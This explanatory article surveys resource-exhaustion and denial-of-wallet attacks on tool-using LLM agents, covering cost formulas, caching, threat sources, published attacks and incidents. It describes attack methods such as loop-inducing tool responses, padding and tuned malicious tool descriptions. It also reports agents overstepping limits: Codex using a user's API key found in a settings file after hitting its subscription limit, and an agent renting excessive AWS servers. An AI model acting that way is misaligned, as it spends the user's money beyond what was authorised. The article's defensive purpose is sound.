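# Availability and resource exhaustion attacks against tool-using language model agents

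## How tool-using agents consume tokens, time and money

Availability and resource exhaustion attacks stall a tool-using language model agent, slow it down or run up its costs, often without getting it to do anything forbidden. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It calls an outside tool, such as a search engine or a company database, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it has an answer. A tool response is whatever comes back from the call, including an error message, a long delay or nothing at all. A response can do damage if it is enormous, late or in a broken format, or if hundreds more follow it. This can happen without an attacker, since a tool with a bug can send exactly the same response as a hostile one and cost the agent's operator just as much.

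### One task from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks an agent which supplier invoices are overdue. The host, the program that runs the loop, assembles a first request from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's question. It sends this to the model provider, the company whose hardware runs the model. The model returns a structured call to the invoicing tool. The host forwards the call to the tool server, which looks up the invoices and returns a list. The host then appends the call and the list to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the provider again. The model returns a second call, for recent payments to compare with the invoices. The host fetches those and sends a third request, and the model writes its answer.

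| Part | Who runs it | What it uses up | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The agent's operator | Worker processes, memory, open connections | The operator |
| Model | A provider, or the operator on its own machines | Billed tokens, or GPU time and electricity | The operator |
| Tool server | The operator or an outside company | Its own computing, sometimes paid calls to further services | The server's owner, or the operator if the tool charges per call |

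The operator pays for nearly all of what an agent consumes, but whoever controls the tool server determines how big each response is and how long it takes. The model does not track the total either. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "local cost blindness" in *Persistent Billable State*. The model chooses its next call based on the state of the task, while the host holds the spending figures. Unless the host adds those figures to the conversation, the model cannot distinguish an extremely expensive session from any other.

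Many hosts and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes its roles: the host, the servers, and the clients, which are connection managers inside the host that each handle one server. A server registers each tool with a plain-language description, and the model chooses among tools largely based on those descriptions. The July 2026 revision of MCP made each request to a server self-contained and left the host to keep track of the conversation. MCP also recommends checking structured results against the tool's declared format. This helps with malformed responses, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a response can match its declared format and still take excessive resources to process.

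### Tokens, retained history and caches

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are everything the host sends, and output tokens are everything the model generates, including its tool calls and, for reasoning models, the reasoning that precedes an answer. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens because the model generates them one at a time but can process input in parallel. Input and output together must fit into the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. If a tool response overfills the window, the host has to cut something or the request fails.

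A model has no memory from one call to the next. Either the host resends the earlier messages and tool responses each time, or the provider stores them and feeds them back in. Zhang and colleagues note that both designs can carry old tool responses into later billed inputs. This retained history causes most unexpected charges, as invented numbers for the invoice task show. Suppose the first request is 3,000 tokens, each tool call 100, the invoice list 5,000 and the payment records 2,000. The three requests then contain 3,000, 8,100 and 10,200 input tokens. The operator pays for 21,300 input tokens, although the distinct text totals only 10,200.

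If the invoicing tool returns 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, perhaps because someone broke a date filter, the operator pays for 111,300 input tokens. The 45,000 extra tokens add 90,000 to the bill because the model processes the list in both of the later requests. In longer tasks, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls if the responses stay the same size.

Deleting old responses would stop this, but it also tends to make the agent fail its task. Zhang and colleagues tested deletion on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, with models from two providers. The agents completed 2 of the 12 for each provider. When the host kept a compressed version of the responses instead, they completed 10 and 11. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it explains why hosts keep history.

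Prompt caching reduces the cost. If a request opens with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, caching cuts the input cost of the ordinary invoice task from 6.4 cents to 3.4, and of the task with the oversized list from 33 cents to 18. Both fall by almost half, but the oversized list still makes the task about five times as expensive. The savings can also be smaller, because some providers charge a premium for writing to the cache, cached text expires after a period without use, and a host that edits an early part of the history loses the discount on everything after the edit.

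The provider reuses the key-value cache in this way. As a model processes text, it computes for every token a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it will need again for each later token. Keeping them in GPU memory avoids recomputing them at every step, but takes up space in proportion to the length of the text. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs about 330 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a conversation of 60,000 tokens takes up nearly 20 gigabytes. All the requests that a machine is serving share this memory. When it runs short, other people's requests wait, so one agent's bloated conversation can slow down unrelated agents. Operators who rent a model by the token mostly leave this problem to the provider, but those who run the model in-house have to manage it themselves, although they have no token bill.

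Researchers differ on which tokens to count. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measure cost in output tokens, which they call the dominant driver of both fees and computing load, and treat input growth as secondary. Zhang and colleagues focus on input tokens. Each choice fits the attack studied. Zhou and colleagues examined tool servers that get the agent to write very long tool calls, while Zhang and colleagues examined long responses that the host keeps resending. In the invoice example, with 500 output tokens at $15 per million, input accounts for almost nine-tenths of the uncached bill. An operator who watches only one count will miss attacks that mainly inflate the other, and the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

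An agent can take up time without using tokens. While the host waits for a slow tool, it sends nothing to the provider, so token charges don't increase. But the task is stalled, the employee is waiting, and the host's worker process and connection remain occupied. A dashboard that shows only spending won't show that the agent has hung.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

Availability is the security property that a service works when its legitimate users need it. A denial-of-service attack disrupts availability by crashing the service or using so much of its capacity that little remains for anyone else. An agent under such an attack may never finish its task, or may finish too late for the result to be useful.

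Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for excessive metered computing, sometimes without disrupting the service. The idea comes from cloud computing, where platforms add capacity automatically under load, so a flood of traffic that would have overwhelmed a fixed server can instead increase the customer's bill. Security researchers first studied this under the names economic denial of sustainability and fraudulent resource consumption. In 2021 Kelly and colleagues formalised denial of wallet for serverless computing, in which the customer pays for each run of a function instead of renting a server. MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses lists the underlying flaw as asymmetric resource consumption, in which an adversary can cause excessive consumption without having to "invest equivalent work".

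Agents change who makes the expensive requests. In the serverless case, the attacker typically sends them. In the case Zhang and colleagues describe, a legitimate user starts the task, and the victim's host makes every billed call with the victim's credentials. The attacker only supplies text, which the host pays to process repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the cost of an attack keeps growing if there is no session budget, while with one the attack can use up the authorised amount and interrupt the task. For most operators, an interrupted task is much better than a growing bill, but an agent that handles urgent alerts may be an exception. Its operator should decide which outcome is worse before setting the budget.

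### Where persuasion comes in

Prompt injection is text that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside a document or tool response. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and MCP does not enforce a boundary between them, as Shen and colleagues note.

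Resource exhaustion causes harm through the size, timing, form or number of responses. One way to distinguish it from persuasion is to imagine replacing the words of a response with neutral filler of the same length, delivered with the same delay. If the task still stalls or the bill still rises sharply, the words were not the cause. By this test, the broken date filter is clearly a case of resource exhaustion.

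Many published attacks fail this test or pass it only in part. The baseline attack of Zhang and colleagues combines padding with an instruction that encourages another tool call. They state that their attacks may use indirect prompt injection, because "denial of wallet" describes an attack's goal and allows any means. In the attack of Zhou and colleagues, the tool server withholds the real result and returns notices that prompt the agent to make further, lengthy calls. The agent eventually gets the correct result. With Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, 96.2 per cent of attacked runs both showed the long chain of calls and ended in a correct answer, compared with a success rate of 98.1 per cent with honest servers.

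Published cost multipliers for attacks that cue the agent to call a tool again are a poor guide to the cost of a tool that merely returns too much text. The cue keeps the agent making calls, so the cost keeps growing. Without the cue, the operator pays for the surplus text on each call the task still needs, and then the task ends.

Zhou and colleagues found that prompt filters and monitors of the agent's output rarely flagged their attack, which is not very surprising, since the user's task stays the same and the answer is correct. An agent therefore needs a cap on size and spending as well as a filter for injected instructions, because the cap would not stop a short response that gets the agent to delete a file.

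### "Unbounded consumption" in the OWASP list

Most security teams will consult the top ten risks for language model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. In the 2025 edition, OWASP expanded its guidance on denial of service into a broader category, unbounded consumption, as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* recounts. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines this as an application allowing "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", which results in denial of service, economic losses, model theft and degraded service. Every example scenario in the entry starts with an attacker submitting something to the application, so the familiar remedy, a quota on requests from each source, fits them well. That remedy works poorly for agents, because one well-behaved employee can set off the entire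 expense with a single question.

The 2026 edition, which OWASP released in early August, partly closes that gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives a definition close to the old one, but the emphasis has moved to asymmetry of cost. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new text: "Attackers can trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". According to Invicti, the entry lists tool chains connected through MCP among the things that multiply the cost of one input. It also calls for token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers, which stop further calls after a set number of failures or a set amount of spending.

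Unbounded consumption now ranks sixth in OWASP's top 10 risks for LLM applications, up from tenth. OWASP's download page for the document (OWASP, 2026) does not show the ranks, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the categories in the same order as Invicti. Readers who check OWASP's main page for the list may find the older edition, since the blogger Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that it still showed the 2025 version on August 12.

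The rank is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the weighting, and 6,639 classified incidents in public vulnerability databases account for the rest. Those databases are unlikely to include an unexpectedly large bill that an operator pays without reporting it.

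## Who can exhaust an agent's resources, and which cases are on record

To protect an agent, a defender should first list every source that can send it a response. For each source, the defender should note who runs the service, who can write the data it returns, and which parts of the system any one of those people could not reach if they turned hostile. The defender should then set resource limits in those parts.

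The inventory of sources will usually be longer than the list of tools. In the invoice example, the operator may well run the invoicing tool, but suppliers are also a source because they write the text inside the invoices.

### Sources of tool responses

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, an adversary takes over a remote service that the operator had already approved. The adversary writes the results of the tools they control and can adapt each result to the requests they have seen so far. They have no credentials for the model provider, and they see the conversation, the host's files and the bill only if the agent includes them in a request. They cannot change the user's task, the host's instructions, the list of tools, the rules for keeping history or the budget, so a budget that the host enforces still limits the attack.

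Someone who builds a malicious tool server also writes the names and descriptions that lead the model to choose a tool. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps an attacker. They first tuned a tool's description so that agents would pick it, then tuned its responses using records of how the agents had behaved. With GLM-4.6, agents called the malicious tool 93.6 per cent of the time, averaged over four attack goals. When the goal was exhaustion, weighted token costs rose to 32.4 times those of normal runs. The attacks were tuned and tested on the same model, so these figures are probably close to the best an attacker could do with this method.

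Where the server runs also matters. A remote server can only send responses, but a local one is a program on the operator's machine, where it may be able to read files and credentials or interfere with the host. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the local case out of their threat model. It is realistic, though, because many operators install tool servers from public registries, and Shen and colleagues point out that malicious code in such a package runs in every deployment that installs it.

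A skill is an installable package of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. Its author controls the procedure the agent follows and can make it needlessly long, as researchers did in an attack called Clawdrain. A skill that contains only text cannot alter what non-malicious tools return or raise a limit in the host, but one with scripts can be as dangerous as a local server. Criminals already use malicious skills for other purposes. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that VirusTotal researchers found malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw in February 2026. These skills looked like helpful automation packages but installed backdoors and programs that steal passwords and other data.

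People who write the documents and database records that an agent reads control much less. They choose the words and the length, but the tool determines how much of the text reaches the agent and how quickly. They usually can't see the agent's requests either, so they can't adapt to them. But almost anyone can have this much control. If an agent reads a company's inbox, any stranger can send it a very long email. Shen and colleagues list poisoned outside content among their threats, but they mean content with hidden instructions, and a document can use up an agent's resources through length alone.

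Error messages are an easily overlooked way to exhaust an agent's resources. Whoever controls a server writes its errors and can make them as long as any other response. Someone without that control can often trigger an error by submitting a record that the tool cannot read or by overloading the service. They cannot choose the wording, but the agent still has to react to the failure. If the host limits the size of successful results, it should apply the same limit to errors.

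### Five kinds of harmful response

| Kind | Example | What it consumes | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A record that breaks off halfway, or a field with an unusable value | Calls and tokens, as the agent attempts repairs | Format errors, then similar calls with small changes |
| Slow | A search that takes ten minutes | Task time, a worker process, a connection | More unfinished tasks while spending stays flat |
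| Oversized | 50,000 tokens of invoices instead of 5,000 | Input tokens, room in the context window, memory | A jump in input tokens from one model request to the next |
| Flooding | Thousands of alerts, each of which starts a task | Queue space, worker processes, the provider's rate allowance | A growing queue of responses that each look normal |
| Loop-inducing | A notice that the result is incomplete and the agent should call again | Calls, output tokens, retained history | Repeated calls to one tool without progress on the task |

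A malformed response may produce no visible sign of failure if the agent answers from the part it could read. One kind of failure can also lead to another. A malformed record causes a loop if the agent keeps retrying it, and a slow tool becomes expensive if the agent keeps checking whether it has finished.

A slow tool adds to the token bill if the model, rather than the host, does the waiting, because every check uses tokens. For *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, Relux Works examined 3,808 of its sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that 52 of them had used half of all the input tokens. Those 52 used a mode in which Codex restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn and expects it to check again to show that it is still waiting. Each check rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. People probably choose this mode for long tasks, so waiting may not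 explain all of the extra token use.

Existing threat lists cover some of the five kinds better than others. Shen and colleagues compiled MCP-38, a taxonomy of 38 threats, by searching the protocol for things an adversary could control, forge or exhaust, then keeping only the threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or a live system. Resource exhaustion and denial of wallet share one entry, defined as an adversary using crafted chains of tools to trigger unbounded model loops or API calls. The taxonomy groups threats by the type of countermeasure they need, and for this entry's group it recommends monitoring data flows and enforcing quotas.

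*MCP-DPT* (2026), another taxonomy of threats to the protocol, has a similar entry called resource overload. It covers excessive or extremely resource-intensive tool calls, including huge data retrievals and deep recursion, and notes that the damage can spread to other agents on the same machine and to shared tool servers. An agent that makes one ordinary call and waits an hour for the answer fits neither definition, so a team that uses either list as its only checklist could easily test for loops but not delays.

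### Why approving a tool does not limit what it returns

When operators approve a tool, they check its publisher, address, description and argument format. These can all stay the same while the tool's responses change, because the server produces a new response for every call. Allowing only approved tools blocks unknown providers, but, as Zhang and colleagues argue, it doesn't limit how much processing an approved service can cause afterwards.

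In a related problem, the "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the operator has approved it. Shen and colleagues note that MCP gives clients no way to verify that a tool's description or code is still the version they authorised. Cryptographic signatures would help with that, but not with the compromised service that Zhang and colleagues describe, because its description never changes. Even unchanged code can return something harmful if it reads from a database that other people can write to.

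Mandiant investigated a case in which attackers compromised a trusted source. They got into a software company after a developer's AI assistant recommended a package they had poisoned. They then poisoned another package in the company's own official collection, and a second employee installed it. An approval process would probably have allowed that installation because the package came from the company itself. The attackers wanted source code and credentials, but they could have used the same access to send an agent bad data.

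Honest services also change, for example when a table grows or a vendor raises the default number of results per page. Approval is more useful if the operator also records how large a tool's responses normally are, how long they take and how many a task needs, because the host can then enforce limits based on those figures. The operator cannot rely on MCP to impose such limits because, according to Shen and colleagues, the protocol does not require rate limits.

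### Theft of computation

LeechHijack is a research attack that looks like resource exhaustion, but the attacker's aim is to get work from the agent. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, an MCP tool answers legitimate calls with manipulated results that add unauthorised work, which the agent does alongside the user's task. *MCP-DPT* describes the same arrangement, in which the user bears the computing cost and the attacker gets good AI output for free.

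A thief of this kind needs the agent to keep working and the user to remain satisfied, while someone who wants to exhaust the agent needs neither. Theft is therefore more likely to appear as a modest, steady excess in token use than as a stalled task or a sudden bill. A spending cap limits how much the thief can take in one session, but the theft may never reach the cap. The thief also has to get the finished work back somehow, so it makes sense to check what the agent sends to its tools as well as what it receives.

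### Accidents

An agent at a global financial-services provider made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved. The agent, which reconciled anomalies in the accounting ledger, had found a corrupted null value in a field that should have been validly empty. The formatting tool it called failed, and it kept trying to fix the record. It was able to disrupt transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases. The case comes from Mandiant's September report. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers it in its headline, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

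These figures work out to roughly four calls a second at $3.30 each. At $3 per million input tokens, $3.30 pays for 1.1 million tokens, which is more than most agents would send in one model request. The agent may have been using a much more expensive model, or many of the calls may have gone to other paid services. To estimate how much such an hour could cost, an operator needs the price of every paid API the agent can call, because token prices alone could give a figure that is far too low.

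Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught this, because no adversary was involved. That seems right if testing means looking for intruders, but a tester who deliberately made the formatting tool fail would probably have seen the loop within minutes.

Another expensive accident happened in May 2026, when an operator asked an agent to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running Internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator gave the agent a deadline and full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers, then applied its deployment template repeatedly,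 duplicating everything. About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, but eventually reduced the charge to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Nothing in InfoQ's account suggests that a tool response was at fault, so this case is only partly relevant here. It shows that a token budget limits only one of the ways an agent can spend money. A spending alert would not have helped much, because AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. InfoQ recommends alerts on actions such as the launch of a large server, which AWS logs within minutes.

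The third case is smaller, and the evidence is one user's account. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how Codex reached the limit of a flat-rate subscription and then wrote a script that called OpenAI's metered API instead, using the user's API key from a settings file. The calls cost $453 in one day, and the user found out from the billing page. They did not appear in Codex's own request log because the script made them. The user was billed $812 that month despite having set a $600 limit. An inventory should therefore include any credentials that the agent can find, even those nobody meant it to use.

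### Deliberate attacks

In the documented cases of criminals running up other people's model bills, the attackers used stolen credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges and describes underground markets for access to models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a single day. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day after attackers took its access keys.

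In these attacks the criminals call the model directly rather than through the victim's host, so none of the host's limits apply. The useful controls are at the provider or cloud platform, such as short-lived credentials and keys that work only with the models the application needs.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a criminal exhausting a working agent through tool responses. Researchers have shown many times that it is possible, and the AgentDoS study found exhaustion flaws in most of the open-source agents it tested, but there is little evidence from live systems. Shen and colleagues cite a real incident of data theft through MCP, involving private GitHub repositories, but for resource exhaustion they mainly cite the security company Enkrypt AI and OWASP's general guidance.

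The closest real case is a side story from DN42. While the agent was preparing its scan, members of the network deliberately tried to waste its resources. Lan Tian's account includes sections titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", meaning outbound data that AWS charges for, and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent". A tarpit traps automated visitors with slow or endless content. However, InfoQ's explanation of the $6,531 bill mentions only the servers and services that the agent itself ordered, so the bill is better classed as an accident than as the result of an attack.

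One likely reason for the lack of criminal cases is that an attacker who traps an agent in a loop gets nothing to sell, whereas someone who steals a key can resell the model access. That leaves people who want agents to go away (as on DN42), saboteurs, and perhaps owners of tools that charge per call, who would earn money from every unnecessary call. This is guesswork, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate how common such attacks are or to suggest why anyone would carry them out.

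Some attacks may also have been mistaken for bugs. The accounting agent's corrupted value would have looked the same if somebody had planted it. Shen and colleagues note that MCP has no built-in audit trail. A host that compresses old responses may also discard the evidence within the same session. To tell attacks from bugs later, an operator needs to store the original responses separately, with the time and the server that sent them.

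## Estimating the cost of oversized and numerous tool results

When an agent retains its history, the operator pays for each tool result again in every later request, so the cost of a result depends on its length and the number of requests that follow. The operator can estimate the input cost of a session from the size of the first prompt, the average size of a tool result and the number of model calls.

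### The growth formula

Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result has T. The second request contains P + T tokens, because the host has added the first result to the history. The third contains P + 2T, and the last of N requests contains P + (N − 1)T. Together they come to:

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and makes ten model calls, receiving one tool result after each call except the last. The model processes the prompt ten times, the first result nine times, the second eight times, and so on down to once for the ninth, so it processes results 45 times in total. If the results average 1,000 tokens, total input is 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. If they average 10,000, it is 20,000 + 450,000 = 470,000 tokens.

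The formula leaves out the model's own tool calls and reasoning, which are usually added to the history too, so real totals are somewhat higher. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to describe attacks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for ordinary work.

Total input grows quadratically only if the host resends the full history at every step. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on cost and carbon limits for agents, attributes quadratic growth to this resending and found no such growth in a replay of 8,902 human conversations with chatbots. An operator can test a host for this by checking whether the input count that the provider reports climbs with every call in a session.

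In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, the session with small results costs $0.52 and the one with large results costs $3.76. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same input price for its top model. Output costs $40 per million tokens for both models, so attacks that mainly lengthen output need a separate estimate.

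### What caching changes

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $10 per million tokens written to a 30-minute cache and $0.40 per million tokens read from it. If the cache works perfectly, the operator pays the write price once for each piece of text and the read price every time after that. The session with large results then requires writing 92,000 tokens and reading 378,000, which costs $1.07 in total. The session with small results costs $0.13. Caching cuts both bills by about three-quarters, but large results now make the session eight times as expensive, rather than seven.

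Most of the remaining cost comes from processing each result for the first time. At these prices, rereading old results costs more in total than first reading them only after about 52 calls. At Anthropic's usual rates, where a cache write costs 12.5 times as much as a cache read, this happens after about 27 calls. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that cached reads were the largest expense in every phase of coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is consistent with the estimate because coding sessions are long, and the one they trace step by step took 31 rounds.

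Published savings from caching may not carry over to a session full of oversized results. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured savings of 41 to 80 per cent with four models on web research tasks. They attribute most of the savings to their 10,000-token system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each request), and caching only that prompt gave the most consistent benefits. In the example with large results, caching only the 2,000-token first prompt would save 13 cents of the $3.76, because nearly all the input is tool results.

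A host keeps the caching discount if it adds new content only at the end of each request, as Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation describes for its coding agent, Claude Code. Putting the current time near the top of each request would lose the discount on nearly everything. If the host also paid to write each request to the cache, the session with large results would cost $4.70, a quarter more than with no caching, so $4.70 is the safer worst-case estimate.

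### Many small results or a few large ones

Ninety results of 1,000 tokens contain as much text as nine results of 10,000 tokens, but their cost depends on how many model calls the agent needs to collect them. The table uses the same first prompt and prices as before.

| Tool results | Model calls | Input tokens | Without caching | With perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 1,000 tokens, one at a time | 10 | 65,000 | $0.52 | $0.13 |
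| 9 of 10,000 tokens, one at a time | 10 | 470,000 | $3.76 | $1.07 |
| 90 of 1,000 tokens, one at a time | 91 | 4,277,000 | $34.22 | $2.59 |
| 90 of 1,000 tokens, all at once | 2 | 94,000 | $0.75 | $0.92 |

If the model requests all ninety results in one turn, the host returns them together and the model processes them once. Caching makes that session slightly more expensive, because the operator pays extra to store text that no later request uses. If the model requests the results one by one, the bill without caching is 45 times as high. A limit on the size of each result would treat both sessions the same, so an operator also needs to estimate the number of calls to the model.

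The reverse mistake is to count only model calls. An agent that makes ten model calls and receives three 10,000-token results after each of the first nine uses 1.37 million input tokens, which cost almost $11 without caching. For such an agent, T in the formula should be the total size of the results in a typical turn.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues measured the effect of extra turns in ordinary tasks. Among runs of the same task, those with 10 per cent more turns used about 14 to 16 per cent more input tokens. Some of the extra turns came from skills that told the agent to act one step at a time. On one set of business tasks, 56 per cent of the agent's changes to data shared a turn with another change before automated tools rewrote the skill, and at most 0.3 per cent did afterwards. Separating changes can prevent them from overwriting each other. Independent lookups do not carry that risk, so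 they are better suited to sharing a turn.

The cost of a flood of alerts that each start a separate task is easier to estimate, because the tasks do not share a history and their costs add. A thousand sessions like the one in the first row cost $520 without caching and about $130 with it.

### Choosing realistic numbers

The provider's usage report for the first model call gives P. P is often larger than the operator expects because it includes the descriptions of all the tools. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's standard tools for operating a computer add about 4,500 tokens to a request, and those for operating a browser add about 6,600.

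The host's logs give T, but T is an average and can hide one enormous result. Anthropic estimates roughly 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. It is best to price a result as large as the PDF separately, by multiplying its size by the number of requests still to come. If the agent fetches the PDF after the first of ten calls, the nine later requests contain 1,125,000 tokens of it. This adds $9.00 to the bill without caching, or $1.65 with it.

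The context window limits the input cost of a call, and for some agents it may be the only limit. Recent Claude models accept a million tokens at the standard price, so at $8 per million, ten full requests would cost $80.

The number of calls is the hardest of the three to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 coding problems, four times each. On average, the longest run of a problem used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't help much, because the models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were consistently too low. Human experts' difficulty ratings were not a good guide either. An operator should therefore take N from logs of similar tasks and use a high value, such as the 95th percentile, as well as the median.

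### A small test of the formula

Zhang and colleagues tested whether useless text in a tool result reappears in later requests. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to retrieve a three-page document through a search tool. The tool's description never changed, and the agent was free to decide whether to call it. The researchers ran two sessions in each of four conditions. In the first, the tool returned normal pages. In the second, it added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only. In the third, it padded every page. In the fourth, it also padded every page, but the host removed the padding before the next model call.

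All eight sessions completed the task. When only the first page had padding, the three later requests were 404, 407 and 404 tokens longer than in a normal session. When every page had padding, those requests were 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens longer, a total of 2,430 extra tokens, compared with the 2,400 the formula predicts. When the host removed the padding, the final request was within eight tokens of normal.

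The experiment is tiny, and the researchers had to discard the token counts of two sessions because of unexplained jumps. But the remaining counts match the formula too closely for chance to be a likely explanation. The agent fetched three pages in every condition, so the padding did not make it call the tool more often. At $8 per million tokens, the extra input in the worst case would cost about two cents, so padding of this size is a serious expense only in much longer sessions or across a great many of them.

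### How much the attacks cost in DOW-BENCH

Zhang and colleagues found larger costs with DOW-BENCH, a test system they built. They ran 243 sessions, some under attack and some benign, on six model families: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-235B, Mistral-Large, Nemotron-120B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the worst session, total input was 14,293 times the input of the first model call.

The researchers could estimate the cost of 78 sessions, including a few that used other models. The 69 attack sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of the nine benign sessions cost $0.025. Fifty-one of the attack sessions cost more than $0.10, the medium setting for the spending limit, which is one of the paper's four proposed safeguards.

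| What the attack enlarged | Priced sessions | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained input | 63 | $0.86 | $3.40 |
| Number of calls | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 |
| Model output | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 |
| Nothing (benign) | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

Three sessions are too few to conclude that increasing output or the number of calls is less harmful. The categories also overlap, because the attacks that enlarged retained input generally included a cue to keep making calls.

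The figure of 14,293 is easy to misuse because it is a ratio to the size of the first prompt, and the user's request in these sessions was only 2 to 10 tokens long. In the worked example with large results, the first prompt is 2,000 tokens and the same ratio is 235. Shortening that prompt to 200 tokens raises the ratio to 2,260 but lowers the bill by 14 cents, while lengthening it to 20,000 tokens lowers the ratio to 33 and raises the bill to $5.20. For an agent with a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 14,293 would mean 143 million input tokens and a bill of more than $1,100, far more than anything in DOW-BENCH cost.

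Long tasks produce high ratios without any attack. A session of 100 calls with a 2,000-token first prompt and 1,000-token results has a ratio of 2,575. In DOW-BENCH, one benign GPT-4o session reached 209. With Llama-3.3-70B, benign sessions had a median ratio of 42. The median under the simplest input-enlarging attack was 40 because those sessions all ended within two turns. The ratio therefore mostly measures the session's length and how small its first prompt was.

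The dollar figures are more useful, but the comparison with benign sessions is weak because those sessions had a different task. The gap between $3.40 and $0.025 therefore reflects the difference in task as well as the attack. The records also don't show the maximum number of turns or the caching policy, and a higher turn limit could have produced higher costs. The researchers calculated the dollar amounts from token counts at list prices, with no discount for cached text, so the actual bills may have been lower.

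Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which attacked and benign sessions both had four turns and completed the same kind of task. They ran five sessions per condition with each of two providers, and this time included cache discounts in the costs. Sessions with enlarged input cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as benign ones. Retained history raised costs even without an attack. Before cache discounts, the benign sessions cost about 1.6 times the calculated cost of the same sessions without history.

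These modest figures are consistent with the $3.40 session, because four turns leave little time for history to build up and the sessions in the main experiment could run much longer. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the ratio of total to first-call input rose with the average number of turns (a correlation of 0.79). An operator whose agent always stops after four calls can expect roughly the 1.3 figure, but one whose agent has no limit should not rely on it. Putting the agent's own numbers into the formula is more reliable than using either figure.

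### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Repeated history drives the cost, so the host could stop repeating it. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with three tool steps each, using GPT-OSS-120B on the hosting service Groq and Mistral Small 4. The host either kept each old result in full, replaced it with a note of its source, or replaced it with a short summary of its facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

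In one version of the tasks, each new result repeated the facts collected so far, so the agent did not need the old ones. With Mistral, the mean cost of keeping the full history was 36 per cent higher than with deletion and 30 per cent higher than with compression. With Groq, it was 22 and 21 per cent higher. The median differences were only about $0.0001 per session, or $100 per million sessions, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. Input tokens rose by 33 to 46 per cent, more than the cost did, partly because of cache discounts.

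In the other version, each result contained a fact that the agent needed later, so deleting results led to the failures described earlier. Keeping everything led to at least 10 successes out of 12 for each provider, and compression did about as well at a lower cost. The tasks suited compression, though, because they involved things like adding numbers, sorting a list or finding a majority vote, and the host's code could easily tell which facts to keep. With contracts or long email threads, compression would probably discard something important more often.

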